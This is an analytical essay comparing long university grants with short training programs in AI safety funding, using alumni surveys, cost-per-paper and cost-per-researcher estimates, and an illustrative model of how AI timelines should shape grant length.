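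MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. The unsigned analysis of the survey gives no response rate, but if all of the 446 people received it, about 28 percent replied. According to the analysis, engaged and successful people tend to be the ones who answer such surveys, so the results are an upper bound on the program's effect.

The employment results are hard to use even as an upper bound, because the analysis's text and table disagree. The text says that 50 to 80 percent or more of respondents work at AI safety organizations, depending on the cohort. The figures in the table imply that 95 percent of the 106 respondents it covers work at AI safety organizations and that 81 percent work at frontier labs, the companies building the most advanced models. In the newest cohort, every respondent is listed at a frontier lab, and all but one are also listed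 at an AI safety organization. Unless the survey defined both categories very loosely, someone probably miscoded the answers.

The figures on publications and funding look more plausible. The table below combines the cohorts into three groups, with the oldest first.

| MATS cohorts | Respondents | Published since the program | Received funding since the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 to 6.1 | 43 | 79% | 77% |
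| 7.0 and 7.1 | 30 | 73% | 30% |
| 8.0 and 8.1 | 33 | 36% | 21% |

People in the newest cohorts had only just finished when they answered, but more than a third had already published something. Doctoral students would seldom do that in their first three months. The figures for older cohorts are presumably higher partly because papers take time to write and review. The difference may also reflect who replies, since someone who left the field in 2024 has little reason to fill in a MATS survey a year later. The analysis counted blank answers as "no," which would make all the figures too low.

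*MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* gives a less flattering and more believable picture. By December 2024, 17 percent of that group had not found a job, and 22 percent were doing a PhD. One had co-founded an organization, Decode Research. Most had hoped to join a frontier lab, but the retrospective found no clear case of one who did. This appears to be the group that the 2025 survey calls cohort 5.1. The survey's table lists all four respondents from that cohort at frontier labs. They may have found those jobs after the retrospective, they may be unusual, or the table may be wrong. The survey alone is not enough to estimate MATS's success.

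The distinction between short and long funding is also less clear for the 22 percent who went on to a PhD, because their twelve weeks led to several years at a university. The same person will eventually count as a result for both MATS, which made the introduction, and the university, which grants the degree.

### What MATS alumni would have done otherwise

For summer 2026, about 2,200 people applied to MATS and about 120 received offers, or roughly one in 18. Critics could make the same objection to MATS as to Open Philanthropy's doctoral fellowship, that people this capable would have entered the field anyway.

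Ryan Kidd, one of the program's directors, answered that objection when its acceptance rate was still around 15 percent. He wrote that many of the applicants MATS rejects are very good researchers or engineers, and that they can't find anything better. He thinks that without MATS and similar programs, junior researchers would move to a city with a lot of safety research and email mentors in the hope of a reply. This is plausible, and he sees more of these applicants than almost anyone. But he also runs the program, and he conceded that an independent analysis would be better than an internal one.

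In the 2025 survey, alumni most commonly said that MATS had improved their research or technical skills (32 people), while 30 said it had strengthened their résumé, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills make the whole field more capable, whereas the other three benefits help a person get hired ahead of someone else. If a safety organization fills its one vacancy with a MATS graduate instead of an equally good outsider, MATS has changed who does the work without adding anyone to the field.

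MATS could learn more by comparing the applicants it accepts with the runners-up, a test that would also have suited Open Philanthropy's fellowship. MATS scores its applicants, and in 2026 about 600 reached the final stage, most of whom did not receive an offer. Results for that group could be available within two or three years.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, Kidd compared MATS to an index fund that backs many theories of how to make AI safe, so the program is not simply a bet on short timelines, even though it is short. The interview was friendly, as the host, Nathan Labenz, is a donor to MATS, and MATS sponsors his show. Kidd's central estimate for artificial general intelligence was around 2033, with a 20 percent chance by 2028, and he wanted the field to give extra weight to the early scenarios because they are more dangerous. He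 still saw plenty of room for research that would take people decades because, like Vladimir Nesov, he thought AI systems could one day take over that work.

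## How the results of long and short grants compare

CHAI publishes lists of its papers, MATS reports how many of its alumni found safety jobs, and Nuño Sempere graded the Long-Term Future Fund's grants against the fund's expectations. These records have no common unit, so they can't show whether long academic grants achieve more than short ones. A few studies apply one method to several organizations or programs. None was designed to compare grants by length, but some of their figures are relevant.

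### Papers and citations

Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (2020) lists about 360 papers, books and reports that 17 safety-focused organizations had produced since 2016. It includes only works motivated by concern about transformative AI. CHAI and FHI were among the four largest contributors of technical research, alongside DeepMind and OpenAI.

This is good evidence that the long grants went to productive groups, but the method favors such groups. The analysis leaves out blog posts and any paper without a link to one of the 17 organizations. Newcomers on small grants often publish on forums and belong to no organization, so the count would miss much of what short grants produce. Leaving out web posts also changes the trend. The 17 organizations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but technical output rose if web posts are included, though the database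 covered those haphazardly.

Riedel and Deibel divided the credit equally when a paper named several organizations as employers or funders. The acknowledgments in the first paper on assistance games name both CHAI and the Future of Life Institute, so an equal split would give half the credit to CHAI and half to the institute, which funded Russell's short grant. The database can't be used to determine which of them mattered more.

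Citations are no better as a measure. Riedel and Deibel warn that citations show at best how much people discuss a paper, which is as poor a guide to its importance as popularity on Twitter. Papers that overlap with another subject, such as self-driving cars, also have a larger audience and can dominate citation totals. This favors university groups, whose work is often close to mainstream machine learning.

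Another attempt came from Larks, a pseudonymous reviewer. Every year from 2016 to 2021, Larks assessed safety organizations for donors by comparing their research with their budgets. In one of the earlier reviews, Larks admitted having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and said that the weighing of productivity against resources was subjective.

The 2021 review discusses 12 pieces of work from CHAI, which spent $1.25 million that year, or $104,000 for each piece. The same calculation gives $69,000 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small nonprofit, and about $1.9 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. These ratios are useless for ranking the organizations, because the review covered only a sample of CHAI's papers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute kept most of its research private. The reviewer also had conflicts of interest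 that they could not list for confidentiality reasons.

The review's written comments on CHAI are more useful. They say the center engaged better with academic machine learning than many other safety groups did, but that not all of its research concerned existential risk. This fairly describes what a funder gets from a university, where professors and students have their own interests.

No regular comparison of output with spending seems to have replaced these reviews. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a later survey of the field, suggests funding and staff numbers as a rough guide to the size of each research program, but directing donations is not its main purpose.

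### Dividing the money by the papers

The simplest calculation uses CHAI's second core grant. Good Ventures lists it at $11,955,246 over five years, which is $2,391,049 a year. Russell reported 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers in the 12 months to April 2023, so

$2,391,049 ÷ 32 ≈ $75,000 a paper.

This figure is a ratio of two public numbers, not the cost of a paper. CHAI planned to spend only $1.75 million in 2022, and dividing that by 32 gives about $55,000 per paper. Other donors paid for some of the work, and many papers had contributors at other institutions with their own funding.

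The papers are also unequal. Russell's own publication list for that year lists the attack on KataGo twice, once as a preprint and once as a conference paper. The same report includes, among the work of CHAI's research fellows, a machine learning method for diagnosing hepatitis B, which may be worthwhile research but is not a reason to fund an AI safety center.

The largest omission is training. Four students finished PhDs in the same 12 months. Dividing the whole grant among them gives a cost of about $600,000 per graduate, but this treats the papers as free, just as charging the whole grant to the papers treats the training as free. There is no accounting rule for splitting the grant between the two.

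The Future of Life Institute's 2015 competition cost between $85,000 and $92,000 per paper. The difference between that and $75,000 is smaller than the difference made by using CHAI's planned budget instead of its grant. Long and short grants therefore do not visibly differ in cost per paper.

### Dividing the money by the people

AI Safety Camp is a short program better suited to a per-person calculation. Beginners join a team on a research project to test their fit for the field. Arb Research, a research consultancy, estimated with 70 percent confidence that 5 to 10 percent of participants would become safety researchers because of the camp. The organizers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year. The table uses an illustrative figure of 100 participants a year.

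| Participants who become researchers because of the camp | Cost per researcher at $60,000 a year | Cost per researcher at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The last row uses Arb Research's most cautious reading of its survey. This reading treats everyone who didn't reply as unaffected, which gives four converts among 249 participants, or 1.6 percent. Arb thought 7.9 percent was more reasonable.

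Even the most expensive entry is less than a third of the $600,000 for each CHAI graduate. But a CHAI graduate has spent years doing supervised research. Someone leaving the camp may have completed one project and still needs a job, a supervisor and probably more training, none of which the camp's budget covers.

One participant's account shows how much the cost of a single program can leave out. After leaving a job, this person spent four months learning and working on a camp project while also taking an online safety course. They then went through two stages of MATS and did about a year of independent research, with funding for another eight and a half months. The organizers of the camp, the course and MATS, as well as the later funder, could each count the same researcher as a success, and each one's contribution would look inexpensive because the others had paid for the rest of the researcher's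 development.

Comparisons between short programs can also mislead. A commenter on Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp advised against comparing the camp directly with MATS, because some program has to accept most of the people who are seriously interested. MATS can choose from a large pool partly because less selective programs exist.

### A common unit of research

To compare a beginner with a doctoral student, one needs a common unit. The Center for AI Safety commissioned models in 2023 that use a "quality-adjusted research year." One such year is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. For each participant in a program, the modelers calculate

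research years = *e* × *a* × ∫₀⁶⁰ *h*(*t*) *r*(*t*) *p*(*t*) *d*(*t*) *s*(*t*) d*t*.

Here *e* is the value of the person's role compared with a research scientist's, and *a* is the person's ability. The other terms change over a 60-year career: *h* is time spent on research, *r* the relevance of the topic, *p* productivity, *d* the discount for delay and *s* the probability that the person still works in AI. A program's benefit is the total with the program minus the total without it.

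| Program | Cost | Research years added | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| One research scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Workshop at a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |

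The PhD student is hypothetical, though the price is close to the $229,000 that Open Philanthropy's fellowship budgeted per fellow in its first four classes. The modelers assume that the student has ten times average ability and that the grant moves the student from a topic with no relevance to safety to one ten times as relevant as robustness. These two assumptions make each year worth 100 times the standard unit. But a student's time counts for a tenth of a scientist's, students are about half as productive as they will be at their peak, and delay reduces the value further, which leaves 8.7 research years.

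Academic grants do poorly in the table, but the modelers assume that the benefit of funding a PhD student stops when the funding does. For the student group and the stipends, they follow participants through their careers. The comparison therefore leaves out PhD students' later work, which is the main reason to pay for their training.

The models' own numbers allow a rough correction. They value a PhD graduate, on average, at 0.67 of a research scientist, and they discount research by 20 percent for each year of delay. From graduation in year five onward, the discounted years of a career add up to about 1.47. If the grant keeps the graduate on the more relevant topic, it adds at most

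100 × 0.67 × 1.47 ≈ 98 research years.

This is a maximum because it assumes that graduates are always at peak productivity and never leave AI. If *q* is the share of graduates who stay on the topic only because of the grant, the benefit per student is 8.7 + 98*q*. The ranking therefore depends on *q*. Funding a PhD matches the student group when *q* is about 27 percent and the stipends when *q* is about 78 percent.

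The discount rate matters almost as much. At 20 percent a year, research ten years away keeps 11 percent of its value. The modelers chose this rate because subfields of machine learning often grow exponentially, so an early researcher has more influence over where the field goes. They considered 30 percent plausible, and short timelines would be another reason for a high rate. Discounting lowers the estimates most for programs for young people. Allowing for delay, low early productivity and departures from AI cut the estimate for a program for high school students from 3,100 research years to 43, while the same adjustments divided the estimates for professionals by about 14.

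Others think the best safety research will need more advanced models and better concepts than researchers have now. If research becomes 20 percent more valuable each year, a year of research today is worth 0.23 of a year done eight years later. With the modelers' discount, it is worth six of those later years. The two estimates of the value of someone who will finish a PhD in eight years therefore differ by a factor of 26, and evidence from past grants cannot show which is right.

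The rest of the inputs are weak too. The modelers call most of them first-pass guesses, and the Center for AI Safety ran several of the programs itself. They gave their highest score, 29,000 research years per $1 million, to a conference social that cost $5,200. That score depends on a guess that the event very slightly changed what roughly 350 people would study afterward, an effect too small to observe. The modelers also value a professor's time at ten times a scientist's but include no estimate for a grant to a professor or a center. They assign no value to work by policymakers, so CSET would get little credit for sending its staff into government.

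Holton, who wrote the assessment of AI Safety Camp, suggested linking the two methods by assuming that each new researcher contributes ten quality-adjusted, discounted years. At $6,000 to $60,000 per researcher, the camp would then add about 170 to 1,700 research years per $1 million, far more than the uncorrected figure for a PhD. But with a 20 percent annual discount, even an endless career on the standard topic, starting today, is worth only 4.5 research years. Only people who are much better than average or who work on much more relevant topics could reach ten, and there is no particular reason to expect a program open to most beginners to produce them.

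### What drew people into the field

*Introduction & Takeaways*, by Rose, describes a 2020 survey in which Open Philanthropy asked 217 people who already worked on reducing extreme risks what had led them to that work. Open Philanthropy invited those whose careers it expected to do the most good, asked them to name the four most important factors in their own words, and then had them rate 34 organizations, authors and meeting places.

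The strongest influences across several measures included 80,000 Hours (a career advice organization), student and local effective altruism groups, and FHI. Nick Bostrom's writing also did well. CHAI was not in the published lists of leading influences. Student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 40 to 55 percent of the credit that respondents gave to groups. Students run these groups, so their share of the credit is weak evidence about academic grants.

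A second survey, in 2023, had 329 respondents. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, reports the share of them who named each influence among their top four.

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
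| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| FHI | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Global Priorities Institute, Oxford | 5 | 2% |

CHAI does not appear in the published table, whose smallest entries have five respondents. On this evidence, academic centers recruited poorly compared with clubs, advice and conferences, most of which take a person a few hours or days.

Academics did better as writers. FHI and two authors who worked there, Bostrom and Ord, account for 33 respondents, or 10 percent, if no one named more than one of the three. Several of the career stories published with the survey begin with their books. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. This is evidence that academic research attracts people, but only weak evidence in favor of Open Philanthropy's grants, because Bostrom published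 the book before the grants began.

The surveys also miss most of what a center does. They cover what changed the direction of someone's career, so a student who joins CHAI after two years in a university club may name the club. They don't measure whether people stay. Rose notes that the 2020 results are mainly success stories, because people who had left the field were unlikely to be invited. Open Philanthropy could also see who gave each answer, and many respondents worked for organizations it funded.

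The program records don't allow a fair comparison of retention either. MATS reports a higher share of alumni working in safety than CHAI's alumni page shows, but MATS selects people who already want safety jobs and has tracked them for a few years at most.

The grantmaker behind the 2023 figures made a more direct comparison. In 2021 they split their time between technical safety grants and "capacity-building," meaning efforts to bring more people into the field, and judged capacity-building several times as effective, perhaps ten times. They think technical grants have improved since. Their opinion is informed by having done both jobs, but they were also arguing that more people should work in capacity-building.

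### Organizations and policies

No comparable study counts the organizations and policies that grants led to, so the only evidence is individual cases. Both kinds of funding have led to new organizations, such as FAR AI from long grants to CHAI and Apollo Research from short funding through MATS. Short funding has been enough to start organizations, sometimes within months of the training.

The founders' histories make long and short grants harder to compare. Apollo's founder took a master's degree and began a PhD in machine learning to prepare for safety work. He then received a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, paused the PhD, attended MATS and started Apollo. Ryan Kidd was finishing a doctorate in physics when he joined the MATS pilot, after FHI had turned him down, and he now co-leads the program. Both men had years of academic training before MATS, so MATS alone can't be credited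 for either career. As far as the accounts show, Open Philanthropy had not paid for that training.

Long grants have the stronger record in policy. CSET placed people in the White House and Congress, and the short programs have no comparable result on record. But CSET received about $102 million, over 15 times what the Future of Life Institute gave all 37 winners in 2015, and it hired people who already had government experience. CHAI's policy record may not be due to long grants either. In October 2022, Russell lectured on AI at the invitation of the Speaker of the House of Lords. A newcomer with three months of funding would not receive that invitation, but Russell might have received it without a center.

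### Why nobody can match the grants fairly

Funders gave long grants to established professors and the best doctoral students, and short ones mostly to people who had yet to prove themselves. A simple count of results therefore credits long grants with output that is due to their recipients' existing ability. Suppose a professor's group receives $1 million and publishes 20 papers, 15 of which it would have published without the grant. Newcomers who share the same sum publish eight papers, two of which they would have published anyway. The newcomers' grants added six papers and the professor's added five, even though the professor's group published more than twice as many.

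These numbers are invented because nobody has observed the real ones. For the surveys and for Arb Research, people imagined their careers without a program. This is better than ignoring the issue, but people are poor judges of it, and their answers changed with the wording. In a sample of 50 respondents to the 2020 survey, about a fifth named one organization, piece of writing or group as a top influence when writing freely, then preferred a different one when choosing from a list.

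The effects of long and short grants are hard to separate even among recipients who had both. Russell brought ideas and students from his small award into CHAI, so both grants contributed to any later success.

A grant's age can help or hurt it in the comparison. The founding award to CHAI has had ten years to show results, while MATS has existed for less than half as long. But three years in, the CHAI award would have looked like a poor way to train people, because none of its recruits had graduated. Surveys can also understate the influence of programs that are too old or too new. Rose thought that most of the influences recorded in 2020 dated from 2015 to 2018, and few people in 2023 could have named MATS because it had only recently begun.

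A funder could avoid most of these problems by running an experiment. It could choose professors who had narrowly qualified for support, pay them all the same amount each year, and randomly assign them to two or five years of funding. Comparing their students and research ten years later would show the effect of the longer term. No funder in AI safety appears to have tried this, and a funder with short AI timelines has little reason to start an experiment that takes ten years to produce results.

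### The differences that survive

Short programs reach people at a much lower cost. Even the harshest assumption about AI Safety Camp puts its cost at $187,000 per new researcher, compared with $250,000 for a PhD in the Center for AI Safety's models. The surveys also support short programs, since people most often named clubs, career advice and conferences as influences. Founding a center is therefore a poor first step for a funder who mainly wants more people to consider the field.

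Long grants support doctoral training, which short programs don't provide. Twelve weeks at MATS can teach someone to carry out a project, but the program can't award a doctorate or qualify most people to supervise doctoral students. Doctoral training requires years of funding, though not necessarily from an EA donor. Long funding can also keep a group working on an unfashionable problem, as it did with assistance games.

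Funders also learn sooner from short grants. Sempere could assess most of the Long-Term Future Fund's early grants after two years, in time for the fund to change how it chose people. Open Philanthropy had to decide on CHAI's renewal with much less evidence. If funding the center had been a mistake, it would have cost about $17 million before the results of the center's training were known.

The two kinds of funding also depend on each other. Short programs need experienced researchers as mentors and managers, and some of them, such as Daniel Filan at MATS, came through the academic centers. Universities in turn admit students who first learned about the subject in a club or a summer program. A shortage of either kind of funding would eventually reduce what the other could achieve, so even if someone could properly measure one's results per dollar, that figure would not show the effect of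 moving money between them.

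## Whether these grants make the portfolio a long-horizon one

Between 2016 and 2026, Open Philanthropy made grants of $25,000 to $55 million to universities for AI safety work. People can draw opposite conclusions from this record about how patient the funder was.

One argument for calling the portfolio patient is that a funder that wanted results within two years would not have paid for five-year centers at Berkeley and Georgetown, or for students at the start of a PhD. Open Philanthropy launched CHAI with five years of funding and renewed it for five more at twice the rate, and it chose a class of doctoral fellows every year from 2018 to 2022. It often renewed grants, so its support lasted longer than individual terms suggest. Percy Liang's two awards, for example, covered seven years. Outside universities, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) received $3,750,000 over three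 years in October 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). It received another $2,652,500 over two years in February 2019, well before the earlier money was due to run out, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019). No prominent person seems to have defended this reading in print. Karnofsky came closest in 2016, when he wrote that foundations were well suited to supporting fields steadily over long periods.

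A critic can accept all of those facts and still call the portfolio short-horizon. Toby Ord is the named person who comes closest to this view. He thinks the field underrates work that needs five years or more, though he was unsure about the full portfolio. The critic would say that the long academic grants were a small part of the money, and that Open Philanthropy made most of them when it thought transformative AI was probably distant, so it gave up little by waiting for results. As it came to expect transformative AI sooner, it turned to two- and three-year awards and to new organizations outside universities. The critic would conclude that Open Philanthropy never chose slow work over quick work when doing so required a large sacrifice.

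Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, describes the portfolio as diversified across many possible futures. If he is right, it has no single horizon. A funder that doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive should fund some work that helps if it comes early and some that helps if it comes late. Its list of grants will therefore contain evidence for both a short horizon and a long one.

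### Counting the dollars by grant term

These views differ partly over amounts of money, many of which are public. But DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the funder's database, lists each grant's organization, focus area, amount and date without its length. Anyone who wants the length has to read each grant's description, and many descriptions don't include it. The categories also need checking. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a 2022 analysis, relied on the website to count 107 AI grants because the downloadable file put only three in that category.

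The table below is therefore partial. It covers the Open Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving grants described so far whose amounts are known, plus about a dozen others, for a total of about 65 awards. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Period and recipients | Four years or more | Under four years | No known term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through 2021, universities | 85.1 | 59.9 | 12.5 | 157.6 |
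| Through 2021, others | 0 | 37.1 | 2.2 | 39.3 |
| 2022 onward, universities | 7.3 | 8.1 | 23.8 | 39.2 |
| 2022 onward, others | 0 | 143.5 | 205.4 | 349.0 |

Awards of four years or more made up 43 percent of the money through 2021 and 2 percent from 2022 on. All of these awards went to universities, and the longest known term for any other recipient was three years.

The early figure overstates how much of the funding was long-term. It counts the whole doctoral fellowship as long, although few fellows received five full years. More importantly, the sample starts from the well-known academic grants, so it must overstate their share of everything Open Philanthropy funded. The funder's own total gives a better check. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had made more than 320 AI grants worth over $450 million, according to its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The long awards in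 the table come to about $92 million, or roughly a fifth of that. This is a minimum, since some of the grants left out of the table may also have been long, but even a fifth is a substantial part of the portfolio.

Most of that fifth is one grant, the $55 million Open Philanthropy gave to launch CSET, which is 65 percent of all the long-term money before 2022. Without it, the early share falls from 43 percent to 21 percent. Any count by dollars will have this problem because grant sizes are so uneven. The 2022 analysis found no meaningful trend in grant size over time, and its author thought the sizes might well follow a lognormal distribution, with a few very large grants and many small ones.

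The four-year cutoff matters even more. If three-year awards also count as long, the share through 2021 rises from 43 to 89 percent, and the share from 2022 on rises from 2 to 21 percent. Four years is a somewhat arbitrary cutoff, though it is close to the length of a PhD. The share falls after 2021 with either cutoff, so the decline is probably real.

### What happened after 2021

The reason for the fall is clear from the table's bottom row. Coefficient Giving began making very large awards to independent organizations, such as $160 million to Resolution, and these far exceed everything that universities received. Among university awards with a known term, the long share fell only from 59 percent to 47 percent. The shift of money away from universities is much clearer than the shortening of university grants.

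However, that 47 percent comes mainly from one award. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025) records a March 2025 award of £4,251,555 (about $5.4 million) over four years for a program in technical AI governance that supports postgraduate students, postdocs and visiting faculty. The award is very similar in size and purpose to CHAI's founding award, and Open Philanthropy made it a year after Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute. So the funder did not stop making long university grants once its timelines shortened.

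Coefficient Giving made few long-term academic grants. It committed $519 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and 2025 combined. The Oxford award, about 1 percent of that sum, is the only one from those years known to last four years or more.

The main uncertainty is in the column for awards with no known term. One grant, $13,277,348 to MIT in March 2022 for research on trends in AI and their effects, accounts for more than half of the money universities received in such awards after 2021. The database lists about $72 million of AI grants for 2022. If the MIT grant lasted four years, awards known to be long made up 21 percent of that money. If it was shorter, they made up less than 3 percent.

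Even ordinary awards often have no stated term. Open Philanthropy published descriptions of seven AI-related grants, mostly from 2024 and totaling $12.5 million, and none of the descriptions gives a term of four years. Three of the grants lasted two years, including $2 million to Mila and $264,666 to Oxford for a project on protecting advanced AI systems from theft. The Center for AI Safety received an "exit grant" meant to cover about one year. The other three, worth 62 percent of the money, had no stated term. The largest of these was $6 million for RAND's president to spend as he chose.

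A count made soon after a grant year can also miss awards the funder has not yet published. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* found $28 million of technical safety grants for 2024, while Berger later gave a figure of $46 million. Different definitions may explain some of the gap.

### Why a grant's term can mislead

A long award can fund work that produces results quickly. CSET, for example, was producing results within two years. If it is not counted as long-term, long awards for research and doctoral training make up $30 million of the $197 million through 2021, or 15 percent.

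A grant's length can also understate how long-term the work is. MIRI's grants ran for two and three years, but it worked on theoretical problems that nobody expected to solve in that time. According to the analysis of the 2024 technical grants, most of the money went to "meta" work and very few grants aimed directly at making systems safe. The classification is rough, because it relied mostly on the names of the grants. But if it is even roughly right, much of the portfolio consists of things like training programs, whose main benefits come years after the money runs out. Coefficient Giving could therefore be funding a great deal of long-term work even if it makes few long grants.

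So the count shows that long university awards were once a substantial part of the portfolio and are now a small one, but it doesn't measure how much of the portfolio depends on AI arriving late.

### The early bet on OpenAI

The critic's account also depends on Open Philanthropy having made its long grants because it was thinking about distant AI. Its largest award of that period outside academia is hard to reconcile with that account. In March 2017, seven months after launching CHAI, Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, at $10 million a year for three years, according to its *OpenAI General Support* (2017). That was nine times the annual rate of the CHAI grant.

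Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on its partnership with OpenAI than on anything OpenAI would do with the money. It said it wanted to be closely involved with one of the few industry groups trying to build transformative AI. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee the company's safety and governance work, and he planned to visit about once a week.

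Part of Open Philanthropy's reasoning was that AI risk would be disproportionately important if transformative AI came "sooner than expected (within 20 years, or perhaps even sooner)," and that OpenAI would then quite likely have far more influence than any organization that worked only on reducing risk. It made this bet on early AI during the period when, according to the critic, it did not have to worry about early AI. In the same year it gave four-year grants to Liang, to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, and to Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan.

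The staff also wrote that they found it very hard to predict or plan for anything more than ten years away. They ranked building a general field and culture that could react to many situations above any particular line of research. This is probably the best argument for reading the early portfolio as a hedge. A seat on OpenAI's board would matter most if AI came soon, and a field with more professors if it came late, but both would have some value either way.

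A single award may not reflect a funder's view of AI timelines. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Easy access to OpenAI may have influenced the award as much as any forecast did. Open Philanthropy planned an in-depth review, at the end of the three years, of whether its involvement was helping. It does not appear to have published one, so outsiders can't tell how it came to judge its biggest early bet on AI arriving soon.

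### How much a ten-year wait costs

Open Philanthropy's public view of timelines gradually shortened. An early version of *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* said machines might outperform people in most intellectual work in "the coming decades." By 2025, Open Philanthropy thought this was plausible "within a decade or two," and in a call for governance proposals it asked about catastrophic harm in the next 15 years. By 2026, the head of its AI work was writing about the next few years.

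A simple calculation shows how much such changes should matter. It is purely illustrative and does not come from any funder. Suppose the chance that transformative AI arrives is the same every year, and let *m* be the median wait, meaning the number of years by which it is as likely as not to have arrived. The probability that a result due in *L* years comes before transformative AI is then

*S*(*L*) = 0.5^(*L*/*m*).

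The table compares a project that delivers in two years with one that delivers in ten.

| Median wait (*m*) | Two-year result in time | Ten-year result in time | How many times as valuable the ten-year result must be | Share of budget for slow work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 63% | 10% | 6.3 | 14% |
| 10 years | 87% | 50% | 1.7 | 36% |
| 24 years | 94% | 75% | 1.3 | 44% |
| 132 years | 99% | 95% | 1.04 | 49% |

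The bottom row corresponds to Karnofsky's 2016 forecast of at least a 10 percent chance of transformative AI within 20 years. If the chance is exactly 10 percent and the yearly risk never changes, the median is 132 years, though Karnofsky never gave such a median. Because 10 percent was his minimum, a ten-year project could keep at most 95 percent of its value. With a median of three years, a ten-year project has to be more than six times as valuable as a quick one to compete with it.

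The last column gives the best share of spending for slow work. It assumes that quick and slow work would be equally valuable if they arrived in time, and that each doubling of spending on either kind adds the same amount of value. The best split is then proportional to the two probabilities, so the share for slow work is *S*(10) ÷ (*S*(2) + *S*(10)). For a median of three years, that is 0.10 ÷ 0.73, or about 14 percent.

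The exact figure depends on the assumption about doubling, but the pattern should hold whenever each kind of work has diminishing returns to funding. Even a funder who expects transformative AI in about three years should keep funding some slow projects, because the best of them will be better than the hundredth-best quick one. By the same reasoning, a funder with a median timeline of 24 years should still spend more than half its money on quick work. Funders with almost any timeline should therefore have a mixed portfolio, so we can infer little about a funder's timeline from the fact that its portfolio is mixed.

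Real funders are also unsure about *m*. If a funder gives equal weight to medians of three, ten and 24 years, a ten-year result has a 45 percent chance of arriving in time, and the slow share of the budget is 36 percent. But 93 percent of that chance comes from the two longer medians, so even a funder who takes early AI seriously is mostly betting on late AI when funding a ten-year project.

### What the calculation leaves out

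The calculation assumes that a project delivers all its value on one date, but academic grants deliver theirs over several years. CHAI's first papers came within months of its founding award, while the first students it recruited graduated six years after the award. Suppose 30 percent of a grant's value arrives after two years and the rest after ten. With a median wait of three years, the grant keeps 0.3 × 0.63 + 0.7 × 0.10, or 26 percent of its value, compared with 10 percent if everything arrived after ten years.

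AI may also speed up the research. If better tools let a team finish ten years of work in five, the chance of finishing in time rises from 10 percent to 31 percent. This helps a mathematician with a half-finished theory more than it helps a doctoral student, whose timetable also depends on admissions and degree rules. If the tools become good enough to do a junior researcher's work, training junior researchers becomes quicker but less valuable.

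The calculation also treats late results as worthless, though some may keep part of their value, such as a government office with experienced staff or a clear account of what a safe system would have to do. If late results keep a fifth of their value, the ten-year project keeps 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.2, or 28 percent, of its value. Whether a fifth is realistic depends on how transformative AI arrives. A catastrophe would leave nothing for the results to improve. If AI systems quickly became both safe and better than people at research, they could do the remaining work themselves. Slow academic work keeps the most value if the transition is gradual, with several years in which people still make the important decisions and need help with them.

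If the median estimate for AI's arrival is three years away, each of these corrections makes a ten-year project look 2.6 to 3.2 times as good as it does in the simple calculation. The corrections matter much less if the median is 24 years, when halving the research time raises the chance of success from 75 percent to 87 percent. A funder who expects AI soon therefore has more reason than one who expects it later to ask when a university project will start being useful, and whether any of it will still matter if AI arrives first.

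### Testing the idea of a hedge

Berger's description of the portfolio fits almost any list of grants, because every large funder ends up with some quick projects and some slow ones. For the mixture to count as a hedge, the funder should have chosen it deliberately and should keep paying for work aimed at the less likely scenarios, even when it would be easier to stop.

Through 2021, the record meets this standard fairly well. Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it was preparing for a variety of situations, and it gave large sums to both OpenAI and university research. The later record is more ambiguous. In 2025 it assembled a team for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, but it also funded Scott Aaronson's theory research and the four-year program at Oxford. It had given the Centre for the Governance of AI $600,000 over three years in November 2024, according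 to Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)*.

But the known long university awards fell in dollars as well as in share, from about $14 million a year between 2016 and 2021 to $1.5 million a year since. A hedger whose timelines shorten should cut the share going to slow work, but the dollar amount can easily rise when the total budget is growing several times over. Under the illustrative budget rule, even a hedger with a median wait of three years would put about $49 million of the $351 million committed in 2025 into slow work.

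Two facts weaken that comparison's apparently strong case against the hedge. First, the fall depends heavily on two awards. Without CSET's founding grant, and assuming the MIT grant was long, the yearly amount drops only from $5 million to $4.1 million. Second, slow work also happens outside universities. Training programs and independent theory groups could account for the $49 million several times over without appearing in the column of long awards.

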